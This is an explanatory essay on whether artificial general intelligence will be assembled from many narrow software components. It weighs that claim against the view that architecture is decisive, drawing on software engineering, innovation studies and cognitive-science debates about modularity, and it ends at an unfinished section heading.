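# Artificial general intelligence as an assembly of many software components

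## The claim, its terms and how to test it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do the range of intellectual tasks that people can do. Narrow AI is built for one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess or filtering spam. AI research began in the 1950s with the general goal. According to Wang's online introduction, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, last updated February 2026), mainstream researchers turned from general-purpose systems to special-purpose ones in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because the original problem had proved so difficult. A smaller group returned to the general goal in the 2000s, with a book edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin and a workshop of about forty people, both in 2006. By then AI had many working narrow programs and no general one, so it was natural to ask whether engineers could combine the narrow ones into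 a general system.

One view of AGI combines two claims. The assembly claim is that AGI will be a large system made of hundreds of specialised parts, most of them first built for narrow purposes. The architecture claim is that the arrangement of the parts, rather than the parts themselves, will be new and decisive. People often assert both claims together, but one can accept either and reject the other.

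A navigation app illustrates the terms. One piece of the program works out the phone's position from satellite signals, and others store the map, estimate the traffic, search for the quickest route and turn written directions into speech. Each of these is a component, or part, meaning a unit that engineers can build, test and replace separately. An interface is the agreed form in which one part passes information to another. The route finder takes two points on the map and a travel time for each stretch of road, and returns an ordered list of turns. Because the speech part needs only a sentence to produce sound, the company can buy a better voice from another supplier without changing the rest of the app. The architecture is which parts the app has, what each does, and how they exchange information and control. It includes, for example, whether the route finder runs once at the start of the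 journey or again every time the traffic estimate changes.

The app already fits the assembly claim in one small way, because it uses speech synthesis, which was not invented for drivers, but it is still narrow. Molina (2026), in *What Is an Intelligent System?*, applies much the same vocabulary to AI. He defines a system as an artefact that people build from interrelated components for a specific purpose, and he describes its functions (perceiving, assessing a situation, deciding, acting) separately from the components that carry them out. This separation is useful because listing a system's abilities does not identify its parts.

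### The argument in five steps

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument for the combined view runs as follows.

1. General ability requires many different abilities.
2. Each of these abilities needs its own mechanism.
3. Engineers can build the mechanisms separately, for narrow uses.
4. If engineers join the mechanisms properly, the whole has general ability.
5. Therefore the new element in AGI will be the way in which they join them.

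Supporters of the first three premises start from how people already build software. Even in a chatbot that looks like a single mind, ordinary code receives the user's text, converts it into the units that a neural network accepts, and determines what happens to the output. Specialised programs also have large advantages at their own tasks. A chess engine has the rules written into it, so it cannot make an illegal move, and every feature of its design is meant to help it win. ChatGPT in 2023 had learned chess from text and often made illegal moves, but anyone could make it play at superhuman strength by passing the position to Stockfish, a free chess engine, and relaying the reply. A plug-in that connected ChatGPT to Wolfram Alpha, a program for calculation, did something similar for mathematics. A maker of short films could combine a script from a language model, a voice from a speech generator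 and pictures from an image generator at a time when a single network trained on whole videos would have produced very little of use. A firm that rents a specialist system also benefits from data, training and debugging that somebody else has paid for.

Examples of this kind can go out of date quickly, since a general network may catch up with the specialist. Supporters reply that catching up would not settle the matter. People can learn to multiply long numbers in their heads, but hardly anyone bothers, because calculators exist. Similarly, a very capable general model might call a chess engine because doing so takes less computation than finding the move itself. This seems right, but it supports a weaker claim than the assembly claim. A general model that calls a calculator has more than one part, but nearly all of its ability may still come from one of them. Skill in one field may also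 carry over to another, and a system with rigid internal divisions would have difficulty making use of that.

Each premise has its critics. Against premise 1, Peter Voss, an AI developer, argued in 2002 that general intelligence is the capacity to acquire skills and apply them appropriately. In The Kurzweil Library's *Essentials of general intelligence*, he contrasts this capacity with what he calls inherent specialisations, such as speech recognition, expert systems and search algorithms. If Voss is correct, a hundred excellent narrow programs bring AGI no closer unless something in the system can produce another. Whether a collection of such programs could count as AGI depends largely on the definition. Wang reports that many people understand AGI as the ability to solve whatever problems humans can solve, and that critics find this too centred on human beings and outward behaviour. In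 2007, he and Goertzel preferred to speak of a potential to solve any problem in any domain, given the proper experience. A stock of ready-made abilities could in principle meet the first definition but not the second.

Premise 2 has a strong reading and a weak one. On the strong reading, each task has its own mechanism, with one for chemistry, another for contract law and another for cooking. This is hard to believe, since people do chemistry with brains that evolved before anyone did chemistry. On the weak reading, each kind of subtask has its own mechanism, and a whole task draws on many of them, much as a carpenter uses a saw and a drill to build a wardrobe. Goertzel's version is the weak one. In an abstract that appears in DynaPsych's *Table of Contents*, the index of an online journal, he proposes that a general intelligence must have different mechanisms for creating knowledge, matched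 to different kinds of memory, such as memory for facts, for procedures and for experiences.

Even the weak reading could be false. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* defines general intelligence as compact if there are general-purpose problem solvers that are not collections of many distinct narrow ones. The essay, which its author labels exploratory, adds that apparent simplicity does not guarantee compactness. For example, AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, might seem to have a short description but does not count as compact under this definition.

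The objection to premise 3 is that parts that separate teams develop in isolation may lack something a general system needs. Thorisson and Nivel (2009) argue that a machine able to learn anything must have learning mechanisms that span the whole system and can recognise patterns of interaction between components anywhere in the architecture. A speech recogniser and a route planner from different laboratories have no such mechanism, so somebody would have to add it afterwards, which might require rebuilding both. Premise 4 requires that the parts can be joined at all. This is an engineering question, and the long record of attempts is mostly discouraging.

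There is also a gap between premise 4 and the conclusion, because joining the parts properly may be necessary for general ability without being the last step. If researchers found a good arrangement early and then waited twenty years for an adequate long-term memory, the novelty that completed the system would be a part. The conclusion follows only if the parts already exist, or soon will, and researchers lack only the knowledge of how to combine them. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, believed this. *Tumbug* (Atkins, 2024) quotes him complaining in 1990 that he saw nobody building a machine that used three different representations of knowledge and crossed between them. He thought "the missing link" was the combining of approaches, not the approaches themselves.

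### Four positions

Goertzel holds both claims, with a reservation. In an essay for IIIM, the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines, he suspects that the main missing ingredient in AI is an architecture that combines different intelligent components so that they actively help one another. But he wants designers to shape the component algorithms with the whole system in mind, so he does not expect to use off-the-shelf algorithms unaltered.

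Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, accepts that a general intelligence would have many parts but doubts that its architecture matters much. In *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016), notes published by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, he says that the brain appears to contain many modules with different structures, and that one mental task may use several of them. The more modules a system has, the less an improvement to any one of them adds to the whole. He adds that complex biological, economic and software systems typically improve through many small changes to details, and rarely through a change to the central design. The argument is only as good as its assumption that AI belongs in the same class as these systems. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, notes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the course of AI,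 Hanson says his view would change if he saw evidence of single large innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, and in particular evidence of important architectural differences between the brains of humans and other primates.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, holds the reverse combination of views. He thinks a better overall design can matter a great deal, as he believes it did when humans drew ahead of chimpanzees, and *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (Yudkowsky, 2017) rejects the expectation that AI will need many components from a market of specialised suppliers. He still thinks a mind has parts, and *Levels of organization in general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) divides general intelligence into interdependent processes, each with its own internal specialisation, on five levels from code up to deliberation. But he denies that AGI will come through a large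 collection of separately built modules for separate domains.

The remaining combination denies both claims. It holds that general ability comes from one general learning method, given a large enough network, enough data and enough computing power, and does not depend on special parts or an ingenious arrangement of them. The MLSysBook textbook chapter *AGI Systems* treats this scaling hypothesis as one of several competing approaches to AGI, alongside neurosymbolic systems (which combine neural networks with explicit logic), embodied intelligence and systems of many agents.

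| | Architecture decisive | Architecture secondary |
|---|---|---|
| **Many specialised parts** | Goertzel: different components give general intelligence once an architecture makes them support one another. | Hanson: many modules and much accumulated detail; no single change of design moves the whole very far. |
| **No large collection of specialised parts** | Yudkowsky: a better overall design brings broad gains without a market in domain modules. | Scaling view: one general learning method, with size and data supplying the rest. |

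Serious thinkers hold positions in all four cells, so evidence for one claim does not automatically count as evidence for the other. For example, a proof that AGI must have five hundred parts would fit both Goertzel's and Hanson's views without settling their disagreement.

One intermediate view fits none of the table's cells. Open Philanthropy found it plausible that a small number of insights would let an AI quickly learn how to improve in many areas, and that a few learning algorithms might produce a very complicated system. Such a system could contain hundreds of specialised parts, which would satisfy half of the assembly claim, but it would fail the other half because no engineer would have built any of those parts for a narrow use.

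The word "architecture" is also ambiguous. In the strict sense it covers only a system's parts, their roles and their connections. When Yudkowsky credits architecture with the strength of a Go program, he means the whole design, including the program's learning procedure. An engineer who keeps to the strict sense might count a new learning procedure as a change to the parts. Some of the disagreement over whether architecture matters is therefore about what the word covers.

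### Ways of combining, and innovation by rearrangement

Wang sorts the strategies for building AGI by how they produce the system's parts. Hybrid projects develop individual functions first, using different theories and techniques, and connect them later, so the difficulty is making them compatible. Integrated projects begin with an architecture and then design modules to fit it, so the designers must isolate the cognitive functions, specify each one and coordinate them all. Unified projects start with a core system based on a single technique and extend it step by step, so their success depends on how versatile and extensible that technique is. Wang has argued for the unified strategy.

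Only a hybrid system fully matches the assembly claim. An integrated system may have just as many parts, but its builders make them specifically for that system, which is roughly Goertzel's reservation. If hybrid systems can reach general ability, every good narrow program is a potential component of AGI, and progress in narrow AI is progress towards AGI. If only integrated systems can, existing programs are mainly useful as examples to learn from, and most of the parts still have to be built.

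The architecture claim has a counterpart in the study of manufacturing. *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) distinguishes knowledge of a product's components from knowledge of how they link together, and classifies innovations by whether they change the components, the links or both. Its example is a maker of large ceiling fans. A better blade is an incremental innovation, which refines a component within the established design. Central air conditioning is a radical innovation, with new components in a new arrangement. A portable fan is an architectural innovation. It has much the same blade, motor and controls as the ceiling fan, but they interact differently because the motor sits in the room beside the blade and the whole fan has to be small. The fourth type, modular innovation, puts a new kind of component into an unchanged arrangement, as when a digital dialling device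 replaces an analogue one in a telephone.

Established companies have lost strong positions to rearrangements of this sort. In the mid-1970s Xerox, which had invented the core technologies of the plain-paper copier, faced competitors with much smaller and more reliable machines that required little new science. It took almost eight years to bring out a competitive product and lost half its market share in the meantime. RCA's engineers built a prototype portable transistor radio in the 1950s, but the company saw little reason to pursue it. Sony used such radios to enter the American market, for many years with technology licensed from RCA. Henderson and Clark then tested the idea in the industry that makes equipment for aligning semiconductor patterns, which had been through several architectural innovations.

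These cases show that a new arrangement of familiar parts can be the decisive innovation, and that someone can have the parts without knowing how to arrange them. They support the claim about AGI less strongly than they may appear to. Henderson and Clark measured what happened to firms, and a small change in a product can destroy a firm without making the product do anything very new. Henderson and Clark also found that the relative importance of parts and architecture changes over a technology's life. Early on, producers try many arrangements. Early cars, for example, had petrol, steam or electric engines, and some had tillers instead of steering wheels. Once the industry accepts a dominant design, progress comes mainly from better components within a stable architecture.

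### The swap tests

An experimenter can find out directly what matters in a given system by changing either its architecture or its parts, keeping the other fixed, and comparing performance before and after. The first swap test changes the architecture, and the second changes one part or a whole set of parts. Ablation is a cruder version of the second test, in which the experimenter removes one part and measures how much performance the system loses.

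A hypothetical system scores 20 out of 100 on a broad set of tasks. Its owners have a new architecture and a new set of parts, and they try every combination.

| | Old parts | New parts |
|---|---|---|
| **Old architecture** | 20 | 40 |
| **New architecture** | 30 | 90 |

The new architecture alone raises the score from 20 to 30, and the new parts alone raise it from 20 to 40. If these gains of 10 and 20 points simply added up, the system with both changes would score 50, but it scores 90. The other 40 points appear only when the owners make both changes. Statisticians call this an interaction and calculate it from the four scores: 90 − 40 − 30 + 20 = 40.

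An interaction can have an ordinary explanation. If the navigation app gets a traffic estimate that refreshes every minute, but the route finder still runs only once, at the start of the journey, drivers gain a little. If the route finder instead runs continuously but uses last year's average traffic, they also gain a little, if anything. With both changes, the app can steer a driver around an accident that happened five minutes ago, which neither change could achieve alone.

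With these four scores, whether the parts or the architecture matters more depends on which comes first. If the new parts come first, they raise the score from 20 to 40, and the new architecture then raises it to 90. Observers would credit the architecture, which added 50 points to the parts' 20. If the architecture comes first, it adds 10 points, and the parts later add 60. Observers would then conclude that the design had been sound for years and had only lacked good components.

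Averaging over the two orders credits the architecture with 30 points and the parts with 40, a division game theorists call the Shapley value. But this method splits the 40 shared points equally as a rule for dividing credit, not because of anything discovered about the system. The interaction also remains if the gains multiply instead of adding. The new architecture improves the old system's score by a factor of 1.5 and the new parts improve it by a factor of 2, which predicts a score of 60, 30 points below the actual result.

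If the complete system had scored 50, the contributions would have been separable, and the parts would have mattered twice as much as the architecture. Even when the two interact, we can still measure how much the new architecture adds to a given set of parts. It adds 10 points with the old parts and 50 with the new ones. People arguing about AGI seldom specify which parts they are starting from, so two people with different starting points in mind can contradict each other even though both are right.

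The tests are often hard to run on real systems. Parts made for one architecture may not run in another, so the experimenter has to alter them, and those alterations also affect the comparison. Henderson and Clark noticed the same problem in manufacturing, where changing one component, such as its size, often means rearranging the others. They treat their four types of innovation as matters of degree. Engineers may also have used end-to-end training, which adjusts the whole system at once based on its final result, without separately built stages. Such a system has few separate parts that anyone could swap.

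Because the claim is about general ability, the score has to come from a test across many kinds of task. The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that excellent performance on one type of task does not justify assumptions about abilities beyond it. The evidence has to be looser for systems that nobody can take apart and recombine, such as the human brain. Hanson suggests looking at how complex existing broadly capable systems are.

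## Why many parts are hard to combine

The argument for the combined view assumes that engineers can join separately built mechanisms into a working whole. The difficulty depends on the complexity of the whole, meaning how many parts it has, how many of them interact, and how much each part's behaviour depends on that of others. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, describes a complex system as a large number of parts that "interact in a nonsimple way". He means that someone who knows all the parts and the laws of their interaction may still find it hard to work out what the whole will do. A collection of three hundred programs is not complex in this sense if the programs don't interact, but it probably is if they react to one another's output.

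### Links and errors

Three hundred parts form 300 × 299 ÷ 2 = 44,850 pairs, and each pair is a possible interaction that somebody has to design or rule out. Doubling the number of parts roughly quadruples the number of pairs, and the coordination needed in teams of people or AI agents grows the same way. If designers sort the parts into 15 groups of 20, and each group interacts with the others only through a single interface, there are far fewer pairs to consider. Each group contains 190 pairs, or 2,850 across all 15, and the groups form another 105 pairs with each other. The total is 2,955, about a fifteenth of the original number.

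Counting pairs understates the possible interactions, since some faults involve three parts. A navigation app might drop an instruction only when a new traffic estimate changes the route during a phone call, and testers who checked the parts two at a time would miss it. Three hundred parts form 4,455,100 sets of three. Grouping the parts reduces this number too, but only if the groups interact only through their interfaces. We can't determine from these counts whether the abilities behind general intelligence can be divided that way.

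The chance of failure also grows with each step in a task. If a task takes 100 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, all of them succeed only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). Finishing the task 90% of the time would require each step to succeed about 99.9% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the steps fail independently and that nothing catches a failure. If the system detects every failed step and retries it once, both attempts at a step fail only once in 10,000 times, and the chain succeeds 99% of the time. Long chains can therefore work, but they need checks between the parts that can detect bad results.

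### The two watchmakers

Simon's best-known argument for grouping is a parable. Hora and Tempus both make watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers keep interrupting them with phone calls. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces and he has to start again, so he ends up losing his shop. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the unit he is working on, and his business prospers.

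Simon estimates that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch if there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time either man adds a part. He multiplies three ratios to get this figure. Tempus completes one assembly per watch and Hora completes 111 (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), which gives 1/111. An interruption destroys about 100 parts' worth of work for Tempus and about five for Hora, which gives 20. Tempus also needs about 20,000 times as many attempts per completed assembly, because he adds all 1,000 parts without an interruption in only about 44 of every million attempts.

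The estimate is too high by a factor of two. Saltzer (1996) calculates the expected number of steps exactly in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, a set of notes for a computer engineering course at MIT. If p is the chance of an interruption, adding the last of k parts takes 1/(1 − p) tries on average, and the watchmaker has to put together the previous k − 1 parts before each try. Counting the steps this way for every part gives an expected total of (1/(1 − p)ᵏ − 1) ÷ p.

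| | Tempus | Hora |
|---|---|---|
| **Attempts per completed assembly** | about 23,200 | about 1.1 |
| **Average steps per attempt** | about 100 | about 9.6 |
| **Assemblies per watch** | 1 | 111 |
| **Expected steps per watch** | 2,316,257 | 1,174 |

The true ratio is therefore 1,973. Simon's mistake was in his second ratio, which compares the work each watchmaker loses in an interruption. About nine in ten of Hora's attempts are uninterrupted and use all ten steps, so his average attempt takes 9.6 steps instead of five. Correcting this lowers the second ratio from 20 to about 10 and halves Simon's answer.

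Simon warned against taking the number seriously because its assumptions are unrealistic, but he maintained that the time a complex system takes to emerge depends heavily on whether there are stable intermediate forms. Narrow AI programs look like good candidates for such forms, since a chess engine keeps working and remains worth maintaining whether or not anyone ever builds AGI. But Hora's subassemblies fit together because he designed all of them as pieces of one watch, and the parable leaves out the work of finding that design. Saltzer notes that the correct hierarchy can be very hard to find among thousands of plausible wrong ones, and that a hierarchy may also exclude a function the system needs.

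Another of Simon's examples is closer to the problem of finding a design. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a burglar trying combinations blindly would need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If a defect makes each dial click at its correct setting, he needs about 500. An AGI project gets similar feedback if a half-finished system performs measurably better than a quarter-finished one. When most of the gain appears only after both the parts and the architecture have changed, as in the hypothetical swap test, this feedback is weak.

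### Near-decomposability and hidden decisions

Simon calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions among its subsystems are weak but not negligible. Each subsystem then behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run they affect it only in aggregate. His example is a building with perfectly insulating outer walls, good insulation between rooms, and poor insulation between the cubicles within each room. If the temperature starts out uneven, then after a few hours the cubicles in each room have nearly the same temperature, though the rooms still differ. After a few days, the whole building is at one temperature. Once the temperature within each room has evened out, an observer needs only one thermometer per room to track later changes.

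If an AI system were nearly decomposable, a team could work on one group of parts and treat the rest as a few summary figures. Simon concedes that very few imaginable systems are nearly decomposable, though he thinks many natural ones are. His own examples have exceptions. Most industries trade heavily with only a few others, but household consumption has strong links to nearly all of them.

A mind may have several functions that, like household consumption in an economy, are strongly linked to most other parts of the system. Thórisson and Nivel, who called for learning mechanisms that span the whole system, argue that attention and the awareness of time must span it too. In their example, a household robot sees a child stick a screwdriver into an electrical socket. To react, it must drop what it is doing and judge how long it has. This ability would be difficult to add as one more module,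 because every existing module would have to accept interruptions and indicate how urgent its work is. Goertzel hopes that components will help one another when they get stuck, which he calls cognitive synergy, and this also requires a lot of communication between groups of components. Thórisson and Nivel haven't proved that attention must work this way in every possible mind, but their examples make it hard to assume that a mind is nearly decomposable.

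In ordinary software, designers can often create the separation they need. The computer scientist David Parnas proposed in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972) that they first list the design decisions that are difficult or likely to change, then design each module to hide one of these decisions from the others. His example is a program that makes an index by listing each line of a text once for every word in it. The obvious design has one module for each step: reading, rearranging, sorting and printing. Every module then depends on how the program stores the lines, so a new storage format means changing all of them. If one module stores the lines and the others request characters from it, only that module has to change.

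The replaceable voice in the navigation app follows Parnas's rule, since the other parts don't depend on how it makes sound. The rule works when a designer can state what a part does without describing how it does it.

### Parts that learn

Engineers turn to machine learning exactly when they can't specify the desired behaviour in code without relying on data. This makes it hard to keep the parts of a system separate. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), which draws on experience at Google, sums up the problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A learned model weighs all its inputs together, so changing one can alter the best use of all the others.

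Suppose the traffic estimator in the navigation app always reports delays 10% too short, and the route finder has learned to compensate. If an engineer then corrects the estimator, the route finder will keep compensating and the routes will get worse. The estimator still sends the route finder the same kind of number, so nothing in the interface reveals the problem.

When several models vote, replacing one with a more accurate model can also make the system less accurate. If three models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If one is replaced by a model that is right 85% of the time but makes mistakes only on questions that a particular one of the remaining two also gets wrong, the vote is right only 84% of the time, assuming the other model's errors are still independent.

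Sculley and colleagues also found a drawback to reusing general-purpose packages, which proponents of the assembly claim recommend. A mature system might be at most 5% machine learning code and at least 95% glue code, which moves data into and out of the packages. They concluded that writing a clean solution from scratch may be cheaper. The percentages are practitioners' estimates, and they measure lines of code, not difficulty.

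More recent evidence comes from compound AI systems, which combine models with document search, software tools and control code. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, analysed 150 failures from open-source projects and companies. In one, a scheduled job rebuilt a document index using a new model for turning text into numbers, while the part that encoded users' questions kept the old model. The search began returning irrelevant documents, and the language model wrote fluent answers from them for nine days until a user complained. In 51% of the incidents, the system passed all its health checks while giving wrong output. Such failures took 4.2 days to detect on average, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

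Paul and Nandy also injected faults into a test system with six components. Strict rules for the type of data at each interface prevented 92% of what they call integration failures, such as mismatched formats. But such failures made up only 16% of the original incidents, and format rules would not have stopped the nine-day failure. Checking the quality of what passed between components caught 73% of the silent failures. Because Paul and Nandy collected only failures, we can't infer from their incidents how often compound systems fail, or whether single models fail less.

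Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, measured the accuracy lost at interfaces more directly, with something close to a swap test. They had a language model solve mathematics problems in a four-stage pipeline. With the model, stages and instructions fixed, they varied only whether each stage could still see the original problem. Hiding it lowered accuracy by up to 40.5 percentage points in the main set of tests, which covered 21 models, and 70 of the 118 comparisons remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple testing. On one of the two benchmarks, filler text with almost none of the problem's words recovered none of the lost accuracy, so the benefit of seeing the problem did not come from extra length alone. Bu and colleagues also registered a rule for predicting which stage would lose accuracy, but it failed on a held-out test, so they had to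 find the losses by measuring one stage at a time.

*PARM* (2026) reports that a pipeline of smaller expert models could still beat much larger single models on its tests. The researchers had adapted one part, a model that scores candidate outputs, to the pipeline. This approach is closer to Wang's integrated strategy than to a hybrid of ready-made parts. The researchers left tests of other pipeline structures for future work.

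Compound systems can't be trained end to end, which would be the natural way to make their learned parts fit one another. In a single neural network, an algorithm can calculate how a small change to any connection would affect the final error, and adjust all the connections accordingly. The components of a compound system don't allow this calculation, according to the survey *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025), so researchers use substitutes. For example, a second language model may criticise the instructions given to the first, or propose a new arrangement of the parts.

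### Clune's alternative to assembly

Jeff Clune recommends leaving the arrangement to software on a larger scale, for AI as a whole. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) describes the usual route to general AI as a manual one, in which researchers first discover the building blocks of intelligence and somebody later combines them. He lists dozens of candidate blocks, including attention mechanisms, external memory and planning algorithms, and observes that most papers introduce or refine a single block. Researchers rarely mention the second phase, though he thinks it would be a "Herculean" task.

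Clune gives three reasons why the blocks are hard to combine. There are many possible combinations, a version of a block may work well with some partners and badly with others, and a machine made of dozens or hundreds of opaque learned parts would be very hard to debug. The first two problems make each other worse. Thirty blocks with two versions each allow more than a billion combinations. If the best version of each block did not depend on the others, researchers could find the best versions with 60 trials, one for each version of each block. If it does depend on them, testing each block separately is no longer a reliable way to find the best version.

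Language models provide a current example. Their attention layers pass information between different places in a text, and local attention layers connect only some of these places. *Post-Boundary Bridge* (2026) compares two kinds of local layer. When all 20 layers of a model were local, the conventional kind scored 54.27% on a retrieval test and the other kind scored 46.80%. When the model also had some layers that covered the whole text, the other kind was better at retrieval. Choosing a local layer from the all-local results would therefore have made the mixed model worse at retrieval.

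In 2019 the successful combinations Clune could cite had about six to thirteen blocks, and their builders could not work out what each block contributed. He also doubted that academic incentives suited such work, since small teams that publish several papers a year are unlikely to spend a decade on one machine.

Clune's alternative is an AI-generating algorithm, a search process that produces the general system. Its three "pillars" are learning the architecture, learning the learning algorithm, and generating environments that teach useful skills. Clune supports this approach with the history of computer vision. Researchers first programmed vision systems by hand, then applied learning algorithms to hand-designed features such as edge detectors, and from about 2012 let networks learn the whole process. He also argues that Darwinian evolution, a simple algorithm, has already produced human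 intelligence.

Evolution proves that a search process can produce general intelligence, but not that engineers have enough computation to run one. Clune acknowledges that evolution used an unfathomable amount. The argument from history is weaker. Learning replaced hand design in one task after another, but expecting it to replace the hand design of learning systems is an extrapolation. Clune thought his path was more likely to reach general intelligence first, though he was highly uncertain, and he wanted researchers to pursue both paths.

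If he is right that combining the blocks is the hard part, the architecture claim gains support. But if a search process does the combining, as he proposes, it may also invent the blocks. The assembly claim would then be at most half right, as with the learned system that Open Philanthropy found plausible.

### From better glue to self-organisation

Kristinn Thórisson, of Reykjavik University, changed his mind about hand-built integration within two years. In 2007 he argued that researchers couldn't combine AI components because the right ways of connecting them had yet to be invented. Laboratories used incompatible programming languages and data formats, and students left undocumented programs that nobody could reuse. He proposed a common message format, tools for running many modules on several computers, and a website for sharing code. He already believed that the parts of a mind depend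 on one another so closely that a model of one part in isolation would be wrong as well as incomplete. But since nobody knew of an algorithm that would make intelligence grow by itself, he expected progress to come from building systems by hand. His tools had some success. Ten master's students used them to build a simulated market economy with over 40 running modules, of six types, in four weeks.

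By 2009, Thórisson no longer thought better ways of connecting modules would be enough. *From Constructionist to Constructivist A.I.* (Thórisson, 2009) draws on his decade of building modular systems, some with more than 80 modules. One was a radio host that learned to avoid interrupting its guests. His method could scale to millions of lines of code, but he judged its improvement over standard methods to be at best linear, while obscure interactions between modules increased exponentially as systems grew. He wrote that standard methods already struggle with more than five or six medium-sized programs running in parallel. The finished systems also could not reorganise themselves as they learned, because modules depended on particular data formats and some came from companies that did not allow changes.

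Thórisson concluded that self-organising architectures, which grow from a small initial program by interacting with a complex environment, must replace hand-designed ones. Parnas's rule is to hide the internals of a part so that human designers can ignore them, but Thórisson wants very small parts with visible internals so that the system can understand and rearrange them itself. Loki, a program built from such parts, performed in a Paris theatre production in 2005, which showed that software of this kind could run on existing computers. Thórisson acknowledged that its construction and debugging needed much more work, and he did not know whether the parts had to be so small.

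The case against hand design assumes that general intelligence needs an architecture too complex for conventional software methods, including future extensions of them. He calls this an operating assumption. Given his experience, the methods of 2009 would probably have stalled well short of general intelligence. But that experience is much weaker evidence about a system with only a few large parts that acquired most of their internal structure through training. Engineers may still choose those parts and connect them in the ordinary way, but nobody designs their internal structure by hand.

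## The human brain: specialised regions and general learning

The human brain is the only undisputed example of general intelligence, but it would be a precedent for the assembly claim only if most of its parts began as separate mechanisms for narrow purposes. Neurologists have known since the nineteenth century that damage to one region can take away a person's speech and damage to another can take away sight. This shows that regions of the mature brain are specialised, but not how they became so. A region may have evolved as a separate mechanism for one job, or it may have become specialised through learning, as people become surgeons or electricians through training.

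### Minsky's agents and Fodor's modules

The best-known account of the mind as an assembly is Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986). It describes a mind as a society of many small processes, called agents, none of them intelligent alone. In Minsky's example of a child building a tower of blocks, an agent called Builder only switches on other agents at the right moments. These choose a place for the tower, add blocks and check whether it is high enough. The agent that adds blocks relies on others that find a block, pick it up and put it on top.

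Minsky also believed something close to the architecture claim. Young children often think that pouring water from a short, wide jar into a tall, thin one makes more water, but older children don't. Minsky thought the older child had gained a new agent, a manager, rather than a better sense of height or width. When height and width conflict, the manager overrides both and relies on the memory that nobody added any water. He used the name Papert's principle, after his colleague Seymour Papert, for the general idea that crucial steps in mental growth come from new ways of administering existing skills. But his agents are proposals about how a mind could work, and nobody has identified them in a brain.

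The philosopher Jerry Fodor offered more definite criteria in his 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry "Modularity of Mind" (2009, revised 2025) lists nine. A module handles a narrow domain, starts automatically, has intermediate steps that are inaccessible to consciousness, works fast, uses only its own information, produces simple outputs, occupies fixed neural circuitry, breaks down in characteristic ways and develops on a characteristic schedule. A system needs most of these features to count as a module, and Fodor considered encapsulation, the use of only its own information, more or less essential. His standard example of encapsulation is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads on one point inwards and those on the other point outwards. The lines still look unequal to someone who has just measured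 them, so the visual system apparently can't use what the person knows.

An engineer would welcome parts like this, since they need little from the rest of the system. But Fodor thought only perception and language work this way. He denied that the central systems, which form beliefs and make plans, are modular, because anything a person knows may bear on what to believe next. Someone who smells smoke in the evening might think of the toaster, a neighbour's barbecue or a news report about forest fires. Which explanation is best also depends on how simply each one fits with everything else the person believes. An encapsulated system can't work out the best explanation because it has no access to most of this information.

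If Fodor is right, central reasoning is about as far from near-decomposability as a process can be. The brain would then have narrow parts for seeing and hearing, but most of its generality would come from a process that is not an assembly of modules. Fodor was pessimistic about explaining that process, because he thought that the more global a mental process is, the less anybody understands it.

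### Massive modularity

The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby extended the idea of modules to reasoning. They argued in 1992 that our ancestors faced recurring problems, such as finding food and choosing mates, and that specialised mechanisms solve such problems faster and more reliably than general ones. They concluded that natural selection should have produced a mind full of specialised mechanisms, like the blades of a Swiss Army knife. The anthropologist Sperber (2001), in *In defense of massive modularity*, recalls proposing this view in 1994 under the name "massive modularity" and calls it an extremist thesis.

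Cosmides and Tooby's best-known evidence comes from a puzzle with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to check a rule, such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". Fewer than a quarter correctly choose the vowel and the odd number. If the rule is that only adults may drink beer, and each card gives a person's drink and age, about three quarters correctly choose the beer drinker and the child. Cosmides and Tooby inferred that people have a mechanism for detecting cheats. However, Sperber and two colleagues later got similarly good answers with rules unrelated to cheating, by wording the problem so that the relevant cases stood out. People may still have a mechanism for detecting cheats, but the puzzle results can be explained without one.

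The philosopher Peter Carruthers defended massive modularity in 2006 with an argument similar to Simon's parable of the watchmakers. In his view, evolution builds complex organisms step by step, so it must be able to change one component without disturbing the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two counterexamples. The number of an animal's lungs depends on the same developmental mechanisms as its left-right symmetry, and constraints on the growth of the brain seem to prevent one area from changing size independently. Critics also doubt that many specialised devices would outperform a few general ones with access to a library of specialised programs.

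Carruthers could make his thesis plausible only by weakening the definition of a module. He gave up encapsulation, speed, simple outputs and innateness, and later also the requirements that a module have a narrow domain and share no parts with other modules. Barrett and Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in Cognition*, go further and define modules by functional specialisation alone. The whole mind may well be modular in that sense, but a module that shares its circuits with others and depends on a lot of outside information is not the kind of component the assembly claim requires. Even Carruthers, in *Moderately Massive Modularity*, describes the mind as "massively, but by no means wholly, modular".

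### A map with 180 areas

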